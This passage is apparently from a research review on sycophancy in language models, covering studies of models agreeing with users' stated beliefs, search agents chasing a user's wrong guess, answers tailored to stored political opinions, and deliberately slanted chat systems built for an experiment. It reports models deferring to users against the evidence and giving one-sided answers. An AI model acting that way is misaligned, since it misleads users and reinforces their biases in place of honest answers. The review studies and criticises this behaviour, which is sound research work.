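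The absolute size of the effect is less clear. Dubois and colleagues report a gap of 24 percentage points between questions and statements. On a 15-point scale, that would be 3.6 points, yet the median score across all conditions was only 1. Either a minority of very sycophantic answers produced most of the gap, or the percentage refers to something other than the average score.

The comparison may also exaggerate the difference between questions and statements. A neutral question, such as "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?", gives the model no opinion to agree with, so its answer can hardly score high for excessive agreement. This problem doesn't affect the comparisons among statements, where first-person wording and stated belief still increased sycophancy. Sycophancy also fell considerably when the model first rephrased a statement as a question, although the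 user's opinion was the same.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* page, a summary for general readers, suggests that models infer how committed users are to a position and agree more with those who seem more committed. If so, the expressive messages people sometimes send to chatbots would make both the questions and the answers more one-sided. However, the underlying study used single messages written by a model, not by people searching for information, and none of the topics was political. It also didn't include requests for one side's arguments, which are common among one-sided search queries.

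### Newer models and "right?"

GPT-4o scored considerably higher for sycophancy than the two newer models in that study. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, ran a much broader test of whether the problem is going away, with 106 models released over about four years. He asked each model about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a puppy, and required a yes or no. He put each question in a neutral form ("Is Cooper the better choice?") and with each of two tags ("Cooper is the better choice, right?" and "Cooper is the better choice, maybe?"). He asked about both options in each decision so that a model's preference for one option would cancel out.

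In five of six model families, the oldest versions agreed at least as often when the query ended in "right?" as when it was neutral, while the newest versions agreed less often. DeepSeek's models were the exception. With the "right?" ending, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often and GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less often. Claude 3 Haiku agreed 7 points more often, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed 39 points less often.

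This result depends heavily on the neutral question, as the table shows. Percentages are averages across models.

| Neutral question | Agreement with neutral question | With "right?" | With "maybe?" | Models agreeing significantly less / more with "right?" than with neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cooper the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% | 35 / 8 |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% | 14 / 12 |
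| Should I go with Cooper? | 71% | 54% | 75% | 81 / 0 |

When the question was "Should I go with Cooper?", both old and new models agreed less if the user added "right?", so there was no clear trend over time. When the prompt named both options, models often answered no to each, so agreement was already low and could not fall much further. A "no" could also be a refusal to choose, because the format didn't allow "it depends".

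The resistance disappeared when Parikh replaced the tag "right?" with a stated preference, as in "I've settled on Cooper. Is it the better choice?" Agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models, including those that had resisted the tag most strongly. The tag lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement by 28 points, while the stated preference raised it by 48. Both wordings imply that the user wants a yes, so the newer models seem to resist a particular way of asking for agreement rather than the pressure to agree.

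The "maybe?" result seems to contradict *Ask Don't Tell*, where more certainty led to more sycophancy. This is partly because "Cooper is the better choice, maybe?" can mean "might Cooper be better?", and a model could reasonably answer yes to that for either name. That reading is less natural for "I should go with Cooper, maybe?", but agreement was still higher with that wording than with "right?". The two studies also measured different things, since *Ask Don't Tell* graded whole paragraphs for flattery and agreement and the other study counted yes answers.

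Parikh also tested saved versions of four openly published models from different stages of training. Adding "right?" swayed all four at every stage, and training after basic text prediction increased their agreement with a stated preference. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of stating a preference rose from 19 to 42 points during training on pairs of better and worse answers. This fits Shapira and colleagues' account, but it doesn't show that people's liking for agreement caused the increase.

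### Stating a belief and requesting support for it

A user's preference could easily tip a model's answer about which puppy name is better, because the model has no strong reason to prefer either one. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) used more serious topics, from abortion and climate change to whether gravity makes objects fall. They gave six models 160 prompts, ten times each. In half the prompts, the user stated a belief and asked either whether it was true or whether its opposite was true. In the other half, the user also asked for reasons and evidence that either supported or challenged that belief. The models had to answer yes or no and explain briefly.

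Stating a belief in the query had little effect on the models' answers. Depending on the topic, between 43% and 57% of answers agreed with the user. A model that ignored the user's belief would have agreed 50% of the time, because the prompts included opposite beliefs in equal numbers. Agreement was highest on whether the Second World War was justified, where models were about 13 percentage points more likely to take a position when the user held it than when the user held the opposite one. On the French Revolution, the answers leaned slightly against the user.

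Adas and colleagues found that models had a statistically significant tendency to agree with users on four of the ten topics: climate change, freedom of speech, LGBT rights and the Second World War. Even this may overstate the evidence, because they treated ten runs of the same prompt as independent observations in their tests. Of the individual models, only Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-5 Nano agreed with users significantly more than half the time.

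The effect may be smaller than in Parikh's study because the models already favored one side on most of these topics. When a model almost always attributes climate change to human activity, the wording of a query can change its answer only a little, as in the example where agreement started at 1%.

Asking models to argue for one side had a much larger effect. Between 63% and 84% of answers followed the request, depending on the topic. Where 84% did, models were almost 70 percentage points more likely to take a position when asked to argue for it than against it. These requests also changed answers about facts, including whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Setting the models to reason harder made no systematic difference.

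In many one-sided queries, the user is asking for one side's arguments, such as those in favor of sanctuary cities. A model that supplies them is doing what the user asked, which isn't necessarily sycophancy. A model trained to be less sycophantic might give the same answer, and the reader would still see mainly one side, much as readers of ChatGPT's answers to one-sided search terms did.

### Neutral questions from a user with known views

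A user may also have revealed their views in an earlier conversation. ChatGPT can store facts about users in its memory, and users can add custom instructions that apply to every chat. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used both features to give ChatGPT four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination. They then started new chats and asked GPT-4o eight questions about other subjects, without mentioning a party. For comparison, they asked the same questions from an account with no stored opinions.

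Some of ChatGPT's answers differed sharply depending on the political opinions in the user's custom instructions. When asked for three ways to improve the world, it suggested church programs and secure borders to the user with Republican opinions, and universal education, renewable energy and human rights to the user with Democratic ones. Even when two answers covered the same problem, they often stressed different consequences, such as inequality causing unrest in one and weakening democracy in another. Answers about the effects of climate change and recent scientific news were much more alike.

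The study is small, and Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked most questions only once per version, so chance could explain some of the differences. For example, the two Republican versions, one using memory and the other custom instructions, were no more similar to each other (0.23 on average) than to the Democratic versions (0.24 or 0.25). They measured similarity as the number of distinct words that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. The two Democratic versions were more alike, at 0.30, and the account with no stored opinions resembled them more than it resembled the Republican ones.

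If the effect is real, a confirmatory query score can miss part of the problem, because it would count "What are the 3 biggest problems in the world?" as neutral even if the answer leaned toward the user's politics. The effect would also distinguish LLM search from keyword search, where the study that compared queries with search histories found that histories had little influence on the sources.

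### Where search agents went wrong

The models in these tests mostly answered from their training, whereas those that Xiao and Yu tested could look for evidence after the user offered a wrong guess. The table shows where each model failed and how many percentage points worse it did with the guess than on the same question without one. Negative numbers are slight improvements.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Drop in finding opposing evidence | Drop in opening it | Queries containing the guessed name, without → with the guess | Where it mainly failed |
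|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 14% → 79% | Finding evidence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 15% → 68% | Finding evidence |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 0% → 15% | Opening evidence |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12% → 8% | After opening it |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1% → 16% | After opening it |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0% → 2% | After opening it |
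| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% → 6% | No detected loss |
| Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 10% → 14% | No detected loss |
| Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 16% → 29% | No detected loss |

The two GPT models included the user's wrong guess in most of their searches, so the keyword search mostly returned pages that supported it. Luna rarely opened the opposing evidence, but when it did, it adopted the wrong answer in only 12% of runs. The retrieval problem is the same as when users write one-sided queries themselves, except that here the models wrote them.

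MiniMax M2.5 failed differently, in that it usually found and opened the opposing evidence but still gave the user's wrong answer in 45% of those runs, compared with 23% when the user hadn't offered a guess. GLM-5's rate rose from 1% without a guess to 25% with one. These figures may be slightly too high, because the measure counted any incorrect answer that mentioned the wrong name.

The experiment can't show that all of this is sycophancy. A model might repeat a user's guess to please them, or because it treats the guess as a clue from someone who may know the answer. In either case, it would search for the guessed name and lean toward it. The second explanation is reasonable, since correct guesses raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points. Xiao and Yu also had the models make their own guesses before searching. These generally had smaller effects, but they differed in content from the users'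 guesses and were sometimes right, so the comparison doesn't show whether it mattered that a guess came from the user.

### Sycophancy or reasonable updating

It is often sensible for a model to use what a user says. Someone who mentions that their city has just lost federal funding may be providing information the model lacks, and ignoring it would make the answer worse. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that when a model defers to a user's false belief, this generally useful process has failed because the model gives an unsupported claim too much weight.

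One experiment used multiple-choice questions that four recent models had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The claim stayed the same, but the prompt attributed it to different sources. Claims attributed to experts, reference works and lookup tools changed the models' answers far more often than claims attributed to users. Models also adopted a source's answer more often when the prompt gave the source a better track record. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

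The models were also about as likely to adopt the user's wrong answer when told that only a private grader would see their response. Flattery that depended on the audience should have decreased when the user couldn't see the response, so this result is good evidence against it. RLHF could still be the cause, because a model could have learned from raters who liked agreement to agree regardless of who was reading.

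Models also showed some sign of favoring users, following an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Nothing in the prompts suggested that users knew more about what they were asking, though the difference could be reasonable if they tend to.

Even if a model should take a user's belief into account, it can give that belief too much weight. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to its answer to a yes/no question, and a user who is right about such questions 60% of the time disagrees. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, would lower that probability to about 86%, so the model should keep its answer. If the user were right 95% of the time, the probability would fall to about 32%, and the model should switch. Models rarely have information about how reliable a user is, but an unsupported "I believe"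 should usually change an answer only when the model's probability was already close to 50%.

The defence is weakest for political questions, which are partly about values. A user's support for universal health care is little evidence that the policy is good, since millions of people hold the opposite view just as firmly. If supporters get the answer that the policy is good and opponents get the answer that it's bad, the evidence can't support both answers. A model may reasonably use a person's view to choose what to explain, for example by skipping arguments they already know, but that doesn't justify leaving out the other side.

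Reducing sycophancy can also make models less likely to accept credible corrections. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also followed credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even when the source would have corrected a mistake. Instructing a model not to be sycophantic lowered its agreement with both users and credible sources. In two small open models, setting 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero also made the models less responsive to credible corrections, but left their general abilities largely intact.

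Access to documents may ease this trade-off. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, where Sonnet 5 could look up the answer, a user's wrong guess did not detectably reduce its accuracy. That experiment used different tasks, and its users said they were unsure, which may have encouraged the model to check. But searching helps only if the model finds evidence against the guess, and GPT-5.6 Luna usually didn't because it had searched for the guess itself.

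## How an agreeing assistant shapes the next query

An answer that leans toward the user's view may also change what the user asks next. A supporter of sanctuary cities who has just read several arguments for funding them might ask for more and get another one-sided answer. Sharma and colleagues tested this effect on the next query in a second experiment, in which some of the chat systems were designed to take a side.

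### Building a chat system with a side

The task, the three policy questions and the outcome measures were the same as in the first experiment, but every participant now used a chat system, which was neutral, consonant or dissonant. The consonant system supported the view the participant had reported at the start, and the dissonant system opposed it. For example, an opponent of universal health care in the consonant group got a system biased against universal health care. About half of each group saw links to sources, but the researchers pooled the two interfaces because links had made no clear difference before.

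The researchers introduced the bias in two ways. The biased systems searched a database with no articles from the opposing side, though it included neutral articles, which often covered both sides. The researchers also wrote prompts that told the model to slant its answers. In pilot tests, the most extreme prompts made the system give its opinion instead of answering the question, and users quickly lost interest, so the researchers used milder prompts in the final version. The experiment can't separate the effect of the missing articles from the effect of the prompts.

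The researchers recruited 73 people for the consonant group and 75 for the dissonant group. They reused the 75 chat users from the first experiment as the neutral group, for a total of 223 participants.

### Agreement drew out more one-sided questions

The average confirmatory query score was 42.92% with the consonant system, 15.57% with the neutral one and 12.33% with the dissonant one. The table shows this result and the other five outcomes. Marginal differences have p-values from 0.05 to 0.10.

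| Outcome | Consonant | Neutral | Dissonant | Significant differences | Marginal differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory query score | 42.92% | 15.57% | 12.33% | Consonant above both others | None |
| Attitude change toward the side already held, in scale points | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 | None | Consonant above neutral |
| Consonant minus dissonant sentences in the essay | 51.69% | 34.79% | 15.58% | Consonant above dissonant | Consonant above neutral, neutral above dissonant |
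| Agreement with the consonant article minus the dissonant one | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 | Consonant above both others | None |
| Trust in the consonant article minus the dissonant one | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.93 | None | Consonant above both others |
| Perceived extremeness of the consonant article minus the dissonant one | −1.63 | −1.09 | −1.03 | None | Consonant below both others |

The consonant system has a large effect on queries. The scores come to about 1.6 net consonant queries per person with that system, compared with roughly 0.5 with either of the other systems. The standardised difference between the consonant and neutral systems is d = 1.01, and a rough 95% interval for the gap is 18 to 36 points.

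These figures probably understate how strongly the answers affected people's questions, because they include first queries, which participants wrote before seeing any answer. If the first queries in the consonant group leaned about as much as the average query in the neutral group, the group's later queries must have averaged about 53%.

The dissonant system barely changed what people asked. Its score was 3 points below the neutral system's, with a rough 95% interval from 11 points below to 5 points above. If it had shifted people's queries toward its side as strongly as the consonant system shifted them toward the users' own side, the score would have been about −12%.

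The evidence on opinions is weaker than the paper suggests. Its summary reports significantly more polarisation "across all measures" with the consonant system, but compared with the neutral system, only the agreement ratings differed significantly (p = 0.04). Attitudes moved by about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale, which was marginal (p = 0.053). For trust, the overall test across the three groups was not significant (p = 0.057), and the researchers had planned to compare pairs of groups only after a significant overall test.

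Essays were the one outcome on which the dissonant system seemed to have an effect. In an essay of seven sentences, the surplus of sentences supporting the writer's prior attitude was about 3.6 with the consonant system, 2.4 with the neutral one and 1.1 with the dissonant one. The difference between the consonant and dissonant groups is clearly significant, though each group's difference from neutral is only marginal. People who used the dissonant system may simply have included the arguments they had just read, since their attitudes didn't move toward the other side. (The paper gives d = 0.7 for the essays of the consonant group against the neutral one, but the published averages and standard deviations give about 0.37. The printed figure fits the comparison with the dissonant group.)

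### The reused group and the missing queries

The neutral group was reused from the first experiment, which weakens every comparison with it. The paper describes random assignment to six conditions, but participants were not randomly assigned between the neutral and biased systems, so any difference between the two rounds of recruitment could have contributed to the gap. The comparison between the two new groups doesn't have this problem, and the gap in queries there is even larger, at 31 points.

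Both experiments use data from the same 75 people. If those people happened to ask unusually one-sided questions, the first experiment exaggerated the effect of chat and the second understated the effect of an agreeing system.

The paper's query counts are also inconsistent. It reports coding an additional 265 queries, but the session averages imply that the new participants wrote about 557. The 265 figure is probably a reporting error, because the reused group wrote almost exactly that many. The paper's figure of 1,000 additional essay sentences also fits 148 new essays of about seven sentences each, which suggests that the researchers coded all the new material. If they did code only 265 of the new queries, the main result would rest on less than half of the data, and the paper doesn't explain how they would have chosen those queries.

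The paper also reports the same standard deviation, 29.11 points, for the consonant and neutral groups' query scores, but the figures from the first experiment give about 26.4 for the neutral group. With that correction, d is still close to 1.

### Users who did not notice

Participants again rated how biased their system was, with scores above 3 meaning a bias toward their own view. The averages were 3.28 for the consonant system, 3.05 for the neutral one and 2.64 for the dissonant one. People noticed that the dissonant system was biased against their view (p = 0.001 compared with neutral), but the consonant and neutral ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.13). The consonant average was still slightly higher than the neutral one, so some users may have noticed a bias in their favour. But most can't have found it striking, even though their system had no access to any opposing articles.

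People are much better at recognising an assistant that flatters them. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than mildly sycophantic ones (d = 2.32). The two results are compatible because flattery is visible in the answer, whereas users can notice a missing argument only if they already know it. Participants in this study were also asked directly about sycophantic behaviour, while those in the other were asked about bias toward their own attitude, and people tend not to regard agreement with their own views as bias.

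### Matching a partner's style

Sharma and colleagues suggest that accommodation may be part of the explanation. Communication accommodation theory, which originated with Howard Giles, holds that people in a conversation tend to converge in how they communicate, mostly without noticing. Researchers have observed this in posture, pauses, utterance length and word choice. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais (2011), in *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media*, list three possible motives: to communicate more efficiently, to win the other person's approval and to maintain a positive social identity.

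The theory also covers people whose speech diverges, or converges in some ways while diverging in others. In one study, women talking with men matched how often the men paused but diverged from them in laughter. Convergence can also be one-sided, as in another study where Americans matched how often their Japanese partners said things like "uh-huh", but the Japanese partners did not adapt in return.

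To measure convergence, researchers usually pick a feature, such as whether a message contains a negation, and calculate

**convergence = P(reply has the feature, given that the previous message has it) − P(reply has the feature)**

where P stands for probability. Suppose that 30% of someone's replies contain "not", "never" or another negation, but 38% do when the message they are replying to contains one. Their convergence on negation is 0.08. Subtracting the person's normal rate matters because friends often write alike to begin with, and a simple comparison of their messages would mistake this for adaptation.

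Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais studied 215,000 Twitter conversations between 2,200 pairs of users and found convergence on 13 of 14 categories of style words, all except second-person pronouns such as "you". Sharma and colleagues cite this study for the idea of accommodation, but it deliberately excludes words about particular topics. It therefore shows that people copy each other's articles and prepositions, but not whether they copy each other's opinions.

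In some settings, people match the style of those who disagree with them more than that of those who agree. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, analysed 50,389 exchanges between lawyers and justices in the US Supreme Court. Lawyers matched the style of justices who went on to vote against them more than that of justices who voted for them. Wikipedia editors debating who should become an administrator likewise matched those who had voted the other way more than those who had voted the same way. The researchers' explanation is that we depend more on the people we still have to persuade. The lawyers did not adopt the opposing stance, so a person can match someone's style while arguing against them.

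Chatbot users have nobody to persuade, so they may behave differently from lawyers. But these findings make it hard to argue from accommodation theory that people mainly converge toward partners who agree with them.

Self-disclosure is the type of accommodation closest to what the confirmatory query score measures. People tend to reveal more about themselves to someone who does the same, so a chat system that voices opinions might encourage users to voice theirs. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes an experiment by Komura and Nomura in which some features of how people wrote about themselves differed between two chatbot styles. But if reciprocal self-disclosure explained the result, a dissonant system should also have drawn out people's opinions, and it didn't.

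### Models match their users more than users match them

Models can also adapt to their users. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models take over one speaker's part in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, then compared each reply with the human one it replaced. In most tests, the models' replies matched the previous speaker's style better than a random line from the same dataset did, and they often matched it better than the human replies did. In 30 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the models' replies were significantly closer than the human replies to the length of the previous turn, and in 38 they reused significantly more of its words.

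Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, generally converged less than models without that training, although they repeated more names. Blevins and colleagues suspect that models converge because they learn from documents that keep to one style throughout, not for any social reason.

These models were only continuing conversations between other people. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) studied real conversations between people and ChatGPT in eight languages, from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period. The table shows average convergence for English, with two collections of conversations between people for comparison.

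| Who adapts to whom | Function words (such as "the" and "with") | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People to each other, everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People to each other, technical support | 0.020 to 0.022 | 0.103 to 0.104 |

People adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to another person, while ChatGPT adapted to them two to three times as much. This asymmetry appeared in all eight languages. Similarly, *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) reports that replies from every instruction-tuned model tested shared more grammatical structure with the previous speaker than the matching human replies did.

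Nouns matter most for search. Terms like "illegals" and "undocumented families" suggest a stance, and a model that repeats the user's noun presents the topic in the user's own terms. The answer can therefore lean slightly even if the model has no tendency to agree. Users also pick up ChatGPT's nouns four times as much as its function words. Some of this is users staying on topic, but that is also a way the last answer shapes the next query, since a follow-up question is often about something in that answer.

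### Why the dissonant system had so little pull

The near-identical scores for the dissonant and neutral systems rule out some explanations and leave others open.

| What users might do | Predicted effect of a consonant system on the query score | Predicted effect of a dissonant system | Fits the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move toward the system's stance, whatever it is | Rises | Falls | No |
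| Respond to opinions with their own opinions | Rises | Rises | No |
| Move only toward a system that agrees with them | Rises | No change | Yes |
| Ask about whatever the last answer mentioned | Rises | Falls, unless many follow-ups are objections | Yes, if they object often enough |

The idea that people move toward a partner only when it agrees with them fits the numbers well, but partly because it restates them. It needs independent support, and the research on style is, if anything, evidence against it.

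A simpler explanation for the consonant group's result is that people were just asking about the last answer, without any social effect. If an answer lists three benefits of sanctuary cities, the easiest next question is about one of those benefits, and coders would count that question as consonant for a supporter. This would also explain why the result differs from the studies that Hart and colleagues pooled, in which recent support for people's views weakened their preference for agreeable articles. Participants in those studies chose from a ready-made list, whereas in a chat the last answer supplies ideas for the next question.

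The dissonant group is harder to explain this way. A supporter who reads that sanctuary cities increase crime might ask for details, which would count as dissonant, or ask whether the claim is really true, which would probably count as consonant. If both reactions were common, they would cancel out and leave the average close to neutral. People may also pay less attention to answers they dislike, which would leave them with less to follow up on. In the two chat groups, Sharma and colleagues recorded average reading times of 117 seconds for consonant answers and 79 for dissonant ones, though times varied enormously and the paper reports no significance test.

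The existing data could separate these explanations. If people change their queries only when the system agrees with them, the dissonant group should have about as many neutral queries as the neutral group. If follow-ups and objections cancelled out, the dissonant group should have fewer neutral queries and more consonant and dissonant ones. Sharma and colleagues report only the difference between consonant and dissonant queries for each group, which doesn't show how many queries were neutral.

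A new experiment could also separate the effect of agreement from that of content. One version of the system would endorse the user's view and then give balanced arguments. Another would express no view but list only arguments for the user's side. The endorsement should make the next query more one-sided if accommodation explains the effect, whereas the list should do so if people just ask about what they have read.

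### A loop that levels off

Suppose each answer leans partly the way its query did, and each new query leans partly the way the last answer did. A small initial lean would then grow over a conversation. The numbers in this illustration are invented:

**lean of the next query = 0.15 + 0.5 × lean of the last query**

A lean of 0 is neutral and a lean of 1 is fully consonant. A query with no influence from earlier ones would have a base lean of 0.15, and half of each query's lean carries over to the next. The first four queries therefore have leans of 0.15, 0.225, about 0.26 and about 0.28. The increases keep shrinking, and the lean settles at 0.30, because 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30.

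In general, the lean settles at the original lean divided by one minus the share that carries over. In this example, the loop doubles the original lean, but the questions don't keep getting more extreme. If 80% carried over, the lean would settle at 0.75, much closer to an echo chamber.

Lean carries over from a query to the answer and then from the answer to the next query, so weakening either step reduces the carry-over. If answers took on 70% of a query's lean and the next query took on 70% of the answer's, about half would carry over. A more neutral system whose answers took on only 20% of the query's lean would reduce the carry-over to 14%, and the lean would settle at about 0.17. Short sessions also understate the build-up. With half carrying over, a person's first four queries would have an average lean of only 0.23.

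No study appears to have measured the whole loop from query to answer to belief to next query. Leung and Urminsky's experiment with ChatGPT covers the steps from query to belief. Sharma and colleagues' second experiment covers the step from answer to next query, but their biased systems favored a fixed side and didn't become more biased as the user did. With a fixed bias, queries should become more biased once, after the first answer, and then stay about level, whereas in a real loop their bias would increase gradually.

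The equation also treats consonant and dissonant answers as equally influential, which the result for the dissonant system contradicts. If only consonant answers influence the next query, a conversation can drift toward the user's prior attitude much more easily than away from it.

Two studies of style offer a rough parallel, though neither measured stance. Blevins found no consistent change in users' convergence from turn to turn, but notes that a constant rate of adaptation can still make two speakers more alike over time. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) reports that the grammar of two copies of GPT-4o became more similar as they talked.

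### Why people might return to an agreeing assistant

A loop within one conversation matters more if people also prefer the assistants that produce it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They instructed the model to treat the user's actions as justified for half of the participants and as unjustified for the other half.

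People who used the agreeing version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted the model 8 to 9% more. They also rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher, or about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Afterwards, they were more certain that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people in the version published in *Science*. They told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the supposed human higher, but agreement swayed their judgment of the conflict just as much when they believed the reply came from an AI. In a related experiment, giving the replies a warmer, more human tone did not significantly change how right people felt. This suggests that people respond more to the agreement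 itself than to a friendly manner.

Many participants who used the agreeing model described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who used the disagreeing model described theirs that way about as often. The search experiment found a similar result for perceived bias. The agreeing model's apparent impartiality may explain why people want to use it again, because an assistant that takes your side is more satisfying when it seems impartial than when it is obviously flattering you.

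These experiments had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments instead compared an agreeing assistant with one that told people they were in the wrong, so the preference for the agreeing one could be mostly a dislike of criticism.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included an ordinary assistant and used topics closer to political search. In the study, 200 people discussed stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, one was told to be strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful.

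Participants liked the objective version least. After statistical adjustment, they rated it lower than the ordinary assistant on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. So people seem to penalise an assistant for disagreeing more than they reward it for extra agreement.

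However, the ordinary assistant already sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three standard tests, while a model unaffected by that view would do so about half the time. People might therefore like agreement only up to the level they are used to. The study also can't separate the effect of agreement from that of tone, since the objective version, which disagreed more, may also have sounded colder.

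Naveed and Fain found little sign that agreement affected how long people kept talking. Conversations averaged 3.28 exchanges with the strongly sycophantic version of the assistant and 3.57 with the objective one, and the differences between versions were not significant (p = 0.71). Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, and how often they did so did not differ significantly between versions. The objective version seemed to lower people's confidence, which fell in 13.9% of discussions with it and 3.6% with the ordinary assistant, but the overall difference in how often this happened narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

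The evidence that people return to agreeing assistants comes only from what they say they would do after a single conversation. Some people may tire of the agreement over longer use. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which draws on users' posts about ChatGPT, describes people who decided its feedback was meaningless once they realised it would validate any position. Others knew it was sycophantic and still valued the support.

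## Whether synthesised answers narrow or widen what people see

Chat search may encourage one-sided questions, but it also stops people from choosing which links to read, so a neutral answer may show them opposing arguments they would have skipped. How much this helps depends on how selectively people click links in web search and on how much of the range of views in the source pages the answer includes.

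### Clicks, seconds and references

In the 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues, about 58% of web searchers' clicks on articles that took a side went to articles they agreed with (4.48 per person against 3.28). This preference is weaker than the 66% that Hart and colleagues' pooled experiments imply for choices from a list. Of the time chat users spent reading answers that agreed or disagreed with them, about 60% went to those that agreed (117 seconds against 79).

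The two percentages are similar, but they don't show that people were equally selective with both systems, because one measures clicks and the other measures reading time. People choose a link from its title and a short preview, before they read the article. Reading time starts once the answer is on the screen, and someone may spend longer on an answer that contradicts their views because they are looking for mistakes in it. An opened article also presents one author's argument at length, while an answer summarises several authors' arguments.

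Reading time also depends on what people asked. The figures appear to be totals per person, and chat users asked more consonant questions than dissonant ones, so they probably had more consonant answers to read. The ratings fit this explanation, because consonant answers received both more thumbs-up than dissonant ones (0.29 per person against 0.21) and more thumbs-down (0.08 against 0.04). If people had simply liked consonant answers better, they should have given more thumbs-down to the dissonant ones. The gap in reading time may therefore involve little or no selective reading, but confirming this would require the time per answer.

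Both gaps are also uncertain. The standard deviations were 4.27 and 3.11 for clicks, and 178 and 112 for seconds. Neither gap would be statistically significant if each person's consonant and dissonant figures were uncorrelated, and both would be near the threshold if the correlation were about 0.5.

Chat and web search differed most clearly in how many sources people opened. Participants clicked an average of 0.43 references per chat session, while web searchers opened nearly eight articles. The links in chat did little to restore the choice of sources that people had in web search.

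People seem to ignore references outside the lab as well. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study of Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries that appear above some search results. When a summary appeared, people clicked one of its sources in only 1% of visits, and they clicked ordinary results about half as often as they did without a summary. But in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a third of people in six countries said they consistently click through to the sources. If they did, the share of visits with a click would be far above 1%, so many of them probably overestimate how often they check.

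### AI answers at *The Washington Post*

Most people read only the answer, so it matters whether the answer covers more than they would otherwise have read. *The Washington Post* tested this in a field experiment on its own search page from 1 October to 7 November 2024. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 37,561 readers in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*. The newspaper randomly assigned 26,639 readers to ordinary search results and 10,922 to the same kind of results below an AI answer that cited up to five *Post* articles.

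The researchers used software to sort the newspaper's archive into 58 topics and estimate how much of each article covered each topic. They called the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the ordinary group "shared information". An article that was 60% about these topics added 0.6 to a reader's total.

They also calculated how many topics each reader's consumption covered:

**effective number of topics = e^(−Σ p ln p)**

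Here p is the share of a reader's consumption that goes to a topic, and Σ is the sum over all topics. Someone who divides their reading equally among four topics has an effective number of 4. If 70% goes to one topic and 10% to each of the others, the number falls to about 2.6.

Readers who saw AI answers consumed 69% more shared information than those who did not. They also covered a wider range of topics on average, with an effective number of topics of 5.55 compared with 4.58. The table shows these results alongside several others that provide context.

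| Measure | Ordinary results | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader, articles and answers | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Shared information per reader, articles only | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Readers reached by shared topics, articles and answers | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| Readers reached by shared topics, articles only | 36.9% | 35.1% |
| Effective number of topics, main topic model | 4.58 | 5.55 |
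| Effective number of topics, refitted topic model | 5.74 | 6.06 |
| Words in opened articles and displayed answers, per reader | 1,710 | 1,953 |
| Searches per reader | 1.75 | 2.26 |

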